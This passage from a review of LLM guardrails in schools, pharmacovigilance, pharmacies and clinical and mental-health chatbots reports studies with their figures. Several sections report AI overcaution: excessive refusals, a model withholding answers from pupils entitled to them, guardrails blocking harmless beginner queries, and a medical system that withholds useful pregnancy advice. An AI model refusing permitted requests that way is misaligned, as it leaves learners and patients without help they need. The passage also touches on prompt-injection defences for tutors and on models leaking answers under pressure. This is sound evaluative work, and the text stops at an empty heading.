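Fei and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the highest F1 on their validation data. A school might prefer a different pair, since F1 doesn't reflect how much a teacher minds an interrupted lesson.

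EGS did better than two general guard models on all three education tests. On one of them, its F1 was 0.912, against 0.878 for Qwen3Guard and 0.732 for Llama Guard 4. It did worse than Qwen3Guard on XSTest (0.904 against 0.951), a test that includes safe prompts to detect exaggerated refusals. Fei and colleagues attribute this to stricter standards for school-age users, which a general test counts as mistakes. Excessive refusal could also explain the lower score.

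A benchmark of 801 harmful prompts for educational settings was also used to test the quality of refusals. A good refusal had to decline clearly, explain the risk and suggest something constructive. A chatbot with only a general safety instruction did this 63.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for one with EGS. The share of replies that complied with the harmful request fell from 34.7% to 2.1%.

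The results were much less favourable under a stricter judge, which classed only 63.9% of the EGS replies as clear refusals, up from 32.7%, and gave 35.6% the worst possible score. The stricter judge scores how specific and convincing a reply is, so it might count detailed safe advice as compliance, or the other judge might count a caring tone as a refusal. The two judges can't both be right, and someone would have to read the replies to find out where the error lies. Fei and colleagues also kept only prompts classified as harmful, so these figures may leave out harmful prompts that the first stage would miss.

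One reported success for EGS involves a request for urban horror stories. Without EGS, Alibaba's Qwen model listed some well-known legends. With EGS, it warned that such stories can cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggested that a user who felt stressed or down talk to family, a teacher or a counsellor. That response might suit an eight-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old studying Gothic fiction would get unwanted advice about stress instead of a story. EGS sorts messages by risk and scenario, but no stage uses the pupil's age or the lesson. It already runs in a production system, but no pupils took part in the study.

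### A trial of withholding answers

The best evidence that an appropriate answer can still harm a pupil comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two mathematics chatbots at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Independent graders marked both the practice and the exam, and both counted towards the students' grades.

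The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. The first group had its notes and textbook. The second could also use GPT Base, a chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a short prompt to tutor students and follow their instructions. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had a much longer prompt that instructed GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution, and included teachers' notes on each problem.

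The table gives scores out of 100. For the chatbot groups, these are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

Students with the plain chatbot did better while they had it, but worse after it was taken away. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. It lowered exam scores by an estimated 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% lower to 7% higher. But although students more than doubled their practice scores with GPT Tutor, they apparently learned no more than those with a textbook.

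Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch, which would explain the harm. The students' most common request was simply for the answer. There is less evidence that the chatbot harmed them by teaching wrong methods. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, but its reasoning errors, though they lowered practice scores, had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. If the researchers are right, a more accurate model would not solve the problem and might make copying more attractive.

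Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, although they had, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school therefore can't rely on students' opinions to find out whether a tutor is helping them.

The safeguards that Bastani and colleagues call guardrails were instructions in the prompt. No separate check inspected GPT-4's replies before the students saw them.

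### What the teachers had to write

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both prompts. The researchers wrote the general part of GPT Tutor's prompt, which tells the model to ask for the student's work before helping, give as little information as possible at first, and confirm a correct answer but ask how the student reached it. For each problem, teachers then wrote one or more solutions and a list of common mistakes, with instructions for responding to each.

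In one problem, the student must find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes contain the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps towards it. If the student has not started, the tutor should ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. A student who says the slope is 2 has taken the number in front of x without rearranging the equation, and the tutor should point this out. A student who proposes 2x − 3y + c = 0 has the right form and only has to find c.

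A mathematics teacher who had chaired the school's department led this work, and another former teacher at the school helped part-time. They followed the education ministry's syllabus and used two additional books for each grade. Their 57 problems covered about 15% of one semester, so at that rate, a full semester in the three grades would need about 380. The printed prompt mistakenly gives the lesson's topic as conditional propositions, though the problem is about parallel lines.

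The trial does not show whether all this writing was necessary, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its general instructions and the teachers' notes, and no group had the instructions without the notes. If the instructions prevented most of the harm, a school could reuse one page of text for every subject, but if the notes did, a teacher would have to write notes for each new problem.

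Bastani and colleagues take the gap in practice scores as evidence that the notes helped. This is plausible for the model in the trial, which got half the problems wrong and needed the correct answers. A current model could solve most of the problems unaided. It might still benefit from a teacher's knowledge of where students go wrong, but the benefit would be smaller than the trial measured.

### Tying the answer to what the pupil knows

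GPT Tutor withheld the full solution from everyone, including students who understood the topic and just wanted to skip a routine calculation. In *SHAPE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that depends on what the student has mastered. They represent a subject as a graph in which arrows run from each concept to those that build on it. The tutor may answer a question directly if and only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires and all the prerequisites of those concepts.

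Otherwise, the tutor should ask a guiding question about a missing concept whose immediate prerequisites the pupil already knows. Suppose a problem requires eigenvalues, which build on determinants, which build on matrix multiplication. A pupil who knows only matrix multiplication should get a question about determinants, since they aren't ready for eigenvalues.

To test this, the researchers built a graph of 211 linear algebra concepts, starting from the topic list of an online course. GPT-5 solved problems from a public dataset step by step and matched each step to a concept. The researchers kept 1,786 problems of medium difficulty and created simulated pupils by removing concepts from the graph, along with everything that built on them. This produced 9,087 pupil-question pairs.

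They gave a range of models a tutoring prompt and measured how often each model withheld the answer when it should, how often it gave the answer when the pupil was entitled to it, and how often replies that correctly withheld the answer included a question about a missing concept. The table shows some of the results for ordinary requests.

| Model | Withheld when it should | Answered when allowed | Asked about a missing concept |
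|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 98.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9% | 38.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 17.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99.3% | 1.1% | 70.3% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 4.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-80B refused to give the answer to almost everyone, including pupils who had mastered every prerequisite, so it would do very well on a test that counted only leaked answers. SocraticLM, a model trained for tutoring, made the opposite mistake and gave nearly everyone the answer. With only a prompt, the strongest general models did well both at withholding answers from pupils who weren't ready and at giving them to pupils who were.

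When the simulated pupils pressed for an answer, however, GPT-5 withheld it only 74.4% of the time in the worse of two tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 only 24.2%. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues take the decision away from the tutor. One model lists the prerequisites, ordinary code compares them with the pupil's record, and the result determines whether another model writes an answer or a question. For ordinary requests, every model tested with this arrangement answered whenever the rule allowed it. Under pressure, GPT-5 now withheld the answer 85.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 92.3%, but the small Qwen3-8B did so only 1.4% of the time. Even if the code reaches the right decision, a language model still writes the reply, and a weak one can fail to follow its instructions.

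One way to keep a tutor from giving away too much is to check its output before the learner sees it. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) treats choosing a teaching move, authorising any disclosure and writing the text as separate steps. It defines a leak as revealing the final answer or the decisive calculation, or narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer has to find the key step. When the researchers tested the parts separately, enforcing a fallback accounted for both the large reduction in leaks and the loss of usefulness. An extra check on the meaning of the text added no reliable benefit.

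Pupils can also collect an answer piece by piece over several sessions. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, David and Narayan (2026) keep a ledger of how much of each solution a tutor has disclosed. A teacher can inspect the ledger without reading the conversation. They warn that too strict a limit on disclosure can block a struggling learner, and they want educators to set the limits and give pupils credit for any step they have demonstrated. As in SHAPE, all their learners were simulated.

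SHAPE's rule also requires information that few schools have. Building the prerequisite graph is feasible in linear algebra but much harder in philosophy, where ideas don't form a sequence of prerequisites. The system also needs an accurate record of what each pupil knows, and it treats each concept as either mastered or not. Even with perfect records, the rule's definition of good teaching would still be untested on pupils. A full worked solution can be the best way to learn a missing concept, but SHAPE would classify it as unsafe.

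Trials with real pupils suggest that withholding answers, or requiring mastery, is not enough. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) varied whether practice software for more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee included AI support, and whether pupils had to show mastery before moving on. The mastery requirement led more pupils to get three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve their results on a later test. Combining it with AI support produced the most encouraging results, but these were only marginally significant. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the value of AI tutoring depends on a structure that turns mistakes into learning.

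Pupils also have to use the tutor to benefit from it. In another Tennessee trial, pupils with access to Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, consulted it on a third of the days they practised and after just 17% of their mistakes, according to LA School Report. They learned about as much as they would have without it.

### False alarms and waiting time

A guardrail that protects answers can discourage pupils from asking for help if it blocks honest questions or makes pupils wait. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) measured both the blocking and the delay for a programming tutor in English and Brazilian Portuguese. The test included 111 harmless queries, such as requests for a hint or help with a bug. A language model helped generate these queries, and Maiorano reviewed them.

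| Defence | Harmless queries blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own layered checks | 0.0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |

Maiorano's checks mostly match patterns and inspect the structure of the text, which takes almost no time. NeMo Guardrails called a large language model, and its average delay alone would exceed the one-second target that Niknazar and colleagues set. The figures depend on the hardware, but a gap this large would probably remain on a different machine.

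The low false positive rate is less certain, because finding zero false positives in only 111 harmless queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. Maiorano's defence also missed more attempts to get round the tutor's rules than either of the other two.

Maiorano considers NeMo Guardrails unsuitable for interactive teaching, but much of the problem was its configuration. On a more permissive setting, it blocked none of the 111 harmless queries, though each query took about 200 milliseconds longer. Prompt Guard also blocked none of them after Maiorano raised its threshold slightly. Schools can change these settings, so the first results alone are not a good reason to reject either product.

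Maiorano wrote the queries in the voices of several types of user, and the average hides differences between them. On its stricter setting, NeMo Guardrails blocked 6 of the 21 harmless queries from "curious beginners" and 1 of the 22 from users testing the system's defences. These numbers are small, but a tutor that blocks beginners' harmless questions is failing the pupils who most need it.

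## How have guardrails been built for clinical and drug-safety work?

Pharmacies and drug companies already keep lists of medicines, tablet strengths and side effects, and some guardrails use ordinary code to compare a model's output with them. These guardrails run quickly, and anyone can trace their results. But a list can't show whether a diagnosis is right. In 2026, an emergency doctor found potentially harmful errors in replies that had passed all of one system's rules.

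### Translating reports of side effects

Trials do not reveal all of a medicine's side effects, so manufacturers keep collecting reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients after it goes on sale. Safety staff search the reports for patterns that might mean the medicine is causing harm. This work, called pharmacovigilance, involves a great deal of text in many languages. The drug company GSK alone has more than four million reports from over two decades.

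*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes three guardrails around a language model that turns GSK's Japanese reports into English narratives. *Scientific Reports* published a later version in 2025.

Hakim and colleagues started from "never events", the term British and American health organisations use for mistakes so harmful and so preventable that they should never happen, such as a severe allergic reaction to a drug the patient should not have had. In a translated report, the main never event is a drug name the model made up, which could start an investigation into the wrong product. They want to remove such errors before anyone reads the translation, because a reviewer who corrects a false name may later remember it as true.

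Their model was mt5-xl, a small multilingual model that they trained further on a collection that included about 131,000 GSK reports in four languages. Drug-safety specialists reviewed 210 of its translations from Japanese, found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in about 60%, and judged only 35% clinically accurate. A current model would probably translate much better, but the guardrails do not depend on which model translates.

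### Comparing drug names

The hard guardrail, called MISMATCH, searches the Japanese report and its English translation for every drug in GSK's dictionary, which also links generic names to trade names. The report fails if a drug appears in one text but not the other.

Suppose a Japanese report describes a rash in a patient taking lamotrigine and valproate, two epilepsy drugs, and the translation describes a rash in a patient taking Lamictal and lamivudine.

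- S = {lamotrigine, valproate}
- T = {lamotrigine, lamivudine}, because Lamictal is a trade name for lamotrigine
- In S but not T: valproate, which the translation has lost
- In T but not S: lamivudine, which the translation has added

The guardrail stops the report and sends it for correction. A reviewer who reads only English would have little reason to suspect that lamivudine, an HIV drug, was not in the original.

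If the translation misspelt lamotrigine as "lamotrigin" everywhere, the report would fail, because the misspelling would not be in the dictionary and the drug would seem to be missing. But if the correct spelling appeared even once, the sets of drug names would match and the misspelt mentions would pass. Because the check compares only these sets, it would also pass a translation that blamed the rash on valproate when the Japanese doctor had blamed lamotrigine.

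Hakim and colleagues tested MISMATCH on 20 cases chosen at random from the 210, and it caught every invented drug name. This is a very small test for an error that must never happen. Even with one invented name per case, catching them all would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. There were probably fewer than 20 invented names, since the drug errors in these cases also included misspellings and mix-ups between generic and trade names.

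The project's pilot study shows how misleading a sample of 20 cases can be. An expert found wrong drug information in 2 of 20 translations (10%), compared with about 60% in the full review.

The better reason to trust MISMATCH is that its code will always flag a drug that is in the dictionary, is spelled correctly and appears in only one of the two texts. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on the quality of the dictionary.

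The researchers applied the same method to side effects, using MedDRA, an international medical vocabulary with about 28,000 preferred terms, but it worked much less well. Even in the existing human translations, many reports had a high share of unmatched side effects. Hakim and colleagues suggest that this is because people describe side effects in ordinary words. A mother may report that her baby "brought up his milk", while MedDRA has "regurgitation". A guardrail that blocked every such mismatch would block many sound translations.

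### Odd documents and uncertain words

The two soft guardrails measure uncertainty. One runs before translation and looks for documents that do not belong in the system. The model converts each token of a document into a list of numbers, and the guardrail averages these into a single list for the whole document. It then calculates the distance between this list and those of the most similar genuine reports in the training data. If the distance is large, the system can discard the document or send it to a person.

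To test this, the researchers mixed genuine reports with 25 unsuitable texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen unsuitable text would have a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine report 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The distance is too weak a signal for discarding documents automatically, since a company that loses a genuine report may miss a sign of harm, but it could help staff decide which documents to look at first.

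The other soft guardrail looks for words the model was unsure of. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary, and the guardrail calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the model is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it gives one of them 97% and the other 3%, the entropy is about 0.19 bits. The guardrail highlights the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, using stronger colours for the top 5% and 1%. Because the cutoffs are percentages of each text, a good translation gets as much highlighting as a bad one.

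Hakim and colleagues then averaged the entropy over each translation and compared it with the specialists' verdicts. The clinically accurate translations had higher entropy than the bad ones, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that the model may have been more confident on the cases it was more likely to get wrong. A reviewer who used the average to decide what to read first would have started with the better translations. Highlighting individual words might still be useful, but the only evidence is one annotated example.

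### The people needed to review 210 cases

Most of the human effort went into assessing translation quality. In the first phase, two specialists fluent in Japanese and English independently reviewed each of the 210 existing human translations. In the second, two specialists reviewed each machine translation against the corrected version, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The two phases required at least 840 reviews. Hakim and colleagues thank 24 GSK safety staff by name for taking part, as well as three students who helped with the second phase and two more staff who helped with multilingual assessments.

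The first phase was necessary even though people had already translated these reports, because the specialists found that only 29 of the 210 human translations had nothing added or missing. Without this phase, the researchers would have graded the model against faulty translations. All this work covered one language pair and one kind of document, and a company would need to do more of it to check translations from German or summaries of medical notes.

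### Withholding a suggestion in a pharmacy

Prescribers often write directions that a patient could misunderstand, such as "500 mg before procedure". A pharmacy technician retypes this as "take one tablet by mouth before procedure", and a pharmacist checks it. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the direction back, the pharmacy records a near miss. Some errors could be fatal if they reached the patient. For example, taking a weekly dose of methotrexate every day can destroy blood cells.

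Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests directions to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy. It works in three steps:

1. Hundreds of rules tidy up the prescriber's abbreviations and jargon.
2. A small language model finds the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency.
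3. Code fills in missing parts from a catalogue of medicines where it can, puts the parts in order and applies five guardrails.

The language model only labels words already in the direction, so it can mislabel them but cannot add an instruction.

Pharmacy specialists labelled 1,000 directions by hand to train the model, and the researchers recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial directions. The model's F1 rose from about 0.70 with only the hand-labelled directions to above 0.99 with the artificial ones, though the test directions were also artificial.

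Pharmacists and quality specialists helped design the guardrails. If any of them fails, MEDIC makes no suggestion.

| MEDIC withholds its suggestion if | Example |
|---|---|
| A part contradicts the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet that the catalogue says to "take" |
| A part has more than one value | "One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb, and the drug needs one | "One tablet daily", with no verb in the catalogue |
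| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "Take by mouth twice daily" |

MEDIC could correct "apply" to "take", since the catalogue contains the right verb. Pais and colleagues chose instead to discard everything the model extracted, because a model that got the verb wrong may have misread the dose as well. Withholding a suggestion creates fairly little extra work here, since the technician can still type the direction by hand, but a tutoring application or a patient's chatbot has no technician to step in.

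The guardrails blocked about 20% of suggestions. Amazon rounded this figure to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the true share could be from 10% to 30%.

To measure the effect, the researchers reviewed suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted the suggestion. They compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million past directions and with Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023. The table gives the number of errors relative to MEDIC's.

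| System | All prescriptions | Only those MEDIC answered |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model trained on 1.5 million directions | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| Claude 2.1, given ten examples | 4.38 | Not given here |

On the prescriptions that MEDIC answered, Claude 2.1 made 4.36 times as many clinically severe errors as MEDIC did. One of Claude 2.1's errors over the full set of prescriptions was an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could kill a patient.

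The model trained on 1.5 million directions was better than MEDIC at the prescriptions MEDIC answered. It did worse overall because it also answered the difficult ones, and its confidence score stayed high even when its answers were wrong. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from withholding suggestions. The comparison slightly overstates this advantage, because it counts a withheld suggestion as no error, even though the technician who types the direction instead can make one.

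These results suggest that using MEDIC's guardrails to decide which prescriptions to answer, and the other model to write the directions, would have led to 42% fewer errors than using MEDIC alone. Pais and colleagues did not try this combination in the pharmacy.

Amazon Pharmacy then replaced its existing suggestion system with MEDIC. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), even though the share of prescriptions with a suggestion rose by 18.3%. This is the best evidence from real use for any of the medical systems described here, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. The result also reflects all of MEDIC, not just its guardrails.

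Part of the effect may come from MEDIC's other function, which compares the technician's direction with the prescriber's and warns of differences. In a test on 795 past errors, it flagged 95.1%. Every direction in that test contained an error, so the test could not measure false alarms. Pais and colleagues also acknowledge that performance in the pharmacy differed from the test result.

In the methotrexate example, MEDIC's comparison should produce a warning if the technician types "daily" for a prescription that says "weekly". If the prescriber wrote "daily" by mistake, the two directions match and the comparison produces no warning. The five guardrails would also pass the direction unless the catalogue listed a frequency for that drug, so a pharmacist would have to notice the mistake.

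### Rules around a clinical chatbot

A prescription has only a few parts, whereas a reply to a clinical question can contain almost anything. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, make such replies easier to check by requiring the model to fill in a form with each one. The form states what kind of action the reply takes (from general education to a diagnosis), how confident the model is, what information is missing and which patient's records it used. Fifteen fixed rules in five groups then check the reply and the form:

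- **Format:** the form must be complete and readable by software.
- **Authority:** a reply to a patient must not diagnose or recommend treatment, and a reply labelled as general education must not contain a dose.
- **Completeness:** the model must not recommend treatment if it has listed essential information as missing.
- **Tools:** the patient number in a records search must match the current patient.
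- **Consistency:** if someone removes information from the question, the reply must not become more specific.

A reply that breaks a rule usually goes back to the model with instructions for fixing it, up to twice. If that fails, the case goes to a clinician. A wrong patient number blocks the reply at once.

Wu and colleagues tested five models with and without the handover to a clinician. The table gives results for their recommended version of the system on 200 artificial cases, as the share of replies that broke a rule and still reached the user.

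| Model | No checks | Checks and handover | Checks, no handover | Replies delivered with handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron, 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The choice of model matters a great deal without the handover. All five models look safe when the handover is in place, but a clinic using Qwen would have to handle almost half of the cases itself, compared with 1 in 200 for a clinic using Gemma.

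Wu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often repairs succeed. Qwen often produced an unreadable form, which left the system with nothing to repair. But the repair success rate doesn't explain Llama's result. In the version without the extra repair prompts, 95.5% of repairs to Llama's replies worked, the same as for Claude, yet the system blocked 69 of Llama's 200 replies outright. Only the rule about patient numbers blocks a reply outright, so Llama's main problem was apparently an error that the system is designed not to repair.

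The low rates in the handover column are also less impressive than they look. No clinician took part in these runs. Instead, the system replaced each withheld reply with a fixed message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. That message breaks no rules, so a system that sent it to everyone would score close to 0%.

A rule violation may not be a medical error. When the researchers trained Llama further on safety examples, its violation rate without checks rose from 12.7% to 51.0% on one benchmark. Its clinical reasoning was intact, and the rate rose mostly because it stopped producing readable forms.

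The most important result comes from a larger test of 2,935 scenarios based on patients' records from three American hospitals. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, with checks and handover, delivered 98% of its replies and had a violation rate of 0.0%. An emergency doctor reviewed 50 of the outputs without knowing the system's verdicts. Of the 30 replies the system allowed, the doctor rated 5 as potentially harmful, including 2 as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

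One doctor reviewed 30 replies, so the true share of harmful replies could be from 7% to 34%. Even 7% would be unacceptable in a system with a reported violation rate of zero. The doctor also found that all 20 fixed messages lacked critical information. None was potentially harmful in itself, but a patient with an emergency needs more than advice to consult someone.

The rules cannot catch some of these errors because they rely on the form, which the model fills in. If the model overlooks a missing test result, it will not list the result as missing, and the completeness check will pass.

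### Separate scores for danger and falsehood

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge the content of a reply directly. Its system for answering patients' questions gives each reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims. It releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it has the reply revised up to three times and blocks it if it still fails.

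The clinical-risk and hallucination scores measure different faults. In one example, a reply that attributes migraines to a made-up hormonal pathway gets a 2 for clinical risk, because nobody is likely to act on it, but a 3 for hallucination. A correct statement about a drug can be clinically risky without being a hallucination if it leads a particular patient to take something unsafe. A developer could not tell from a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, such as ExpGuard's, which fault to fix.

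CareGuardAI also uses a small model to sort each question by risk before the chatbot answers. This model can ask the patient about pregnancy, age or the severity of symptoms, and it then gives the chatbot instructions such as "do not prescribe". On 466 difficult questions, this step alone reduced the share of unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8%. Among prescription requests, the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

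The full CareGuardAI system produced replies that met both thresholds 98.7% to 99.8% of the time on three benchmarks. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the model that generates CareGuardAI's replies, met them 60.0% to 86.7% of the time. But the system's own two scorers determine whether a reply meets the thresholds, so these figures can be no more reliable than the scorers.

The hallucination scorer isn't very reliable. Its AUROC for telling true from false answers was 0.77 on a set of 200 medical answers. Nasarian and colleagues report that it catches obvious fabrications but more often misses false statements that sound plausible, which patients are also less likely to notice.

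An ablation test removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the hallucination score, 42% of replies exceeded the hallucination threshold, compared with 0.5% for the full system. Without the clinical score, 2% of replies exceeded the clinical threshold, again compared with 0.5%. But the version without the clinical score revised 60.5% of its replies, while the full system, which has to satisfy both scores, revised only 0.5%. A stricter condition should lead to more revisions, so it is unclear what these comparisons measure.

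CareGuardAI also shows signs of being too cautious, as Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge. In their opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her healthcare provider, adds that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), and warns against regular or high doses. The researchers classify this as prescribing and give it a 4 for clinical risk. CareGuardAI's reply leaves out these details and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. Some doctors would probably prefer GPT-4o-mini's reply, but no clinicians took part in the study.

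Each answer takes 13.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.2 seconds for a suggestion from MEDIC. A patient might accept the longer wait for a single question, but a pharmacy technician could not accept it for every prescription.

### Which criteria need judgement?

Software can check a criterion by lookup alone when a trusted record contains the answer and the software can find the relevant words in the model's output. Many medical criteria meet only one of these conditions.

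| Criterion | What a check can compare | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The translation has the same drugs as the original | Names in a drug dictionary | Nothing, if the spelling is right |
| The records belong to this patient | Two patient numbers | Nothing |
| The verb suits the medicine | A catalogue entry | Nothing, if the entry is complete |
| The direction matches the prescription | Doses and frequencies | Whether two phrases mean the same |
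| The translation has the same side effects | Terms in a medical vocabulary | Whether ordinary words match a term |
| The reply gives no dose or treatment advice | Patterns such as "take 50 mg" | Whether indirect wording amounts to advice |
| The laboratory result means what the reply says | The normal range | What it means for this patient |
| The drug caused the reaction | Dates and known side effects | Whether something else is more likely |

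For the criteria in the middle of the table, a language model can extract the facts and leave the comparison to code, as in MEDIC and in the clinician-written rules for a mental-health chatbot. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a review of 83 studies, supports this limited role. It found that models were more consistent at extracting and classifying information than at open-ended medical reasoning. When asked to identify dangerous drug combinations, for instance, models often caught the real ones but also reported many that were not in the reference list.

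Some questions have no record to consult, such as whether a drug caused a reaction. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) tested models on 337 assessments of this kind from American safety reports. The researchers had three experts assess each one and used the majority vote as the correct answer. Measuring the recall of a guardrail for this criterion would require the same kind of expert work.

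*Confident but unsupported* (2026), a study of drug-induced liver injury, points out that a reply can cite genuine records and still overstate what they show. Code can confirm that a record exists and contains the quoted words, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the record supports the conclusion.

What code can check also depends on how people record information. Another possible never event that Hakim and colleagues list is misreporting whether a reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, or came back when the patient took it again. A model has to interpret the text if this information appears only in a doctor's narrative, but if the reporting form has a yes-or-no box for it, code can compare the box with the translation. The doctor still has to make the judgement to tick the box, but makes it once, with the patient's history at hand.

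## What happens when clinicians write the rules for a mental-health chatbot?

A guardrail that two clinicians helped write for a mental-health chatbot gave verdicts that anyone can trace, but it altered or blocked most of the replies in a test of acceptable questions. Lyu and colleagues drafted four checks on the chatbot's replies from published guidelines. The clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology and members of the research team, then corrected the checks, settled what each one meant and approved the final version.

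### Four checks

| Check | A reply fails if | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Blocked, with crisis resources shown instead |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply does not suggest seeing a licensed professional | Kept, with a line added suggesting one |
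| Medication | It names a medicine and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it | Blocked |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Blocked |

The clinicians chose literal readings of the checks. A reply that says "Call a crisis line" fails the first check because it does not give the phone number. A reply telling someone with disordered eating that 1,200 calories a day is too low fails the fourth because it contains a number. The fourth check is strict, but an American charity withdrew its eating-disorder chatbot in 2023 partly because the chatbot, Tessa, had given users dieting targets.

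The first two checks depend on how severe the user's situation is. Four things count as crisis signals: thoughts of harming oneself or someone else, or steps towards doing so; an acute spike in distress; a mention of lethal means; and a question about quantities of medication. Any one of them makes the severity "crisis". Otherwise, the severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how much the user's symptoms interfere with daily life. Each is graded as none, mild, moderate or high.

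Much of the clinical judgement goes into the definitions. "I can't take it anymore" counts as an acute spike if the person is talking about their life, but not if they are talking about a breakup. The clinicians also decided that two moderate grades do not add up to a high one.

### From facts to a verdict

In an invented exchange, a user writes that he has felt flat since his divorce, and the chatbot replies that this sounds hard and that a walk or a call to a friend might help. The table gives plausible answers to the sixteen questions about this exchange, along with the value the guardrail uses when the language model, Llama 3.3, cannot determine an answer.

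| Fact | Answer here | Value if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **User's message** | | |
| Indicates a crisis | No | Yes |
| Shows an acute spike in distress | No | Yes |
| Mentions lethal means | No | Yes |
| Asks about a quantity of medication | No | Yes |
| Level of distress | Mild | High |
| Interference with daily life | Unknown | High |
| Context | Neither self-harm nor disordered eating | Self-harm |
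| **Chatbot's reply** | | |
| Contains any crisis resource | No | No |
| Contains 988 or 911 | No | No |
| Suggests a licensed professional | No | No |
| Names a medicine | No | Yes |
| Gives a dose | No | Yes |
| Gives an instruction for taking a medicine | No | Yes |
| Gives a numeric target | No | Yes |
| Affirms harmful behaviour | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | Yes | No |

The user did not mention sleep, work or anything else about daily life, so the model cannot grade the interference and the guardrail fills in "high". Severity is the higher of the two grades, "mild" and "high", so it is also "high". There is no crisis signal or self-harm, so the reply passes the first check. It fails the second because it doesn't suggest seeing a professional. It passes the other two, and the user sees it with a referral added at the end.

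If the model had answered "none" for interference, the severity would have been mild and the reply would have gone out unchanged. If its answer about the spike in distress had been uncertain, the guardrail would have defaulted to a crisis and blocked the reply. The guardrail records which checks failed and which facts it filled in, so a developer can see why this man got a referral. The last fact in the table doesn't affect any verdict and is included only for people who review the record.

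### How two clinicians settled their disputes

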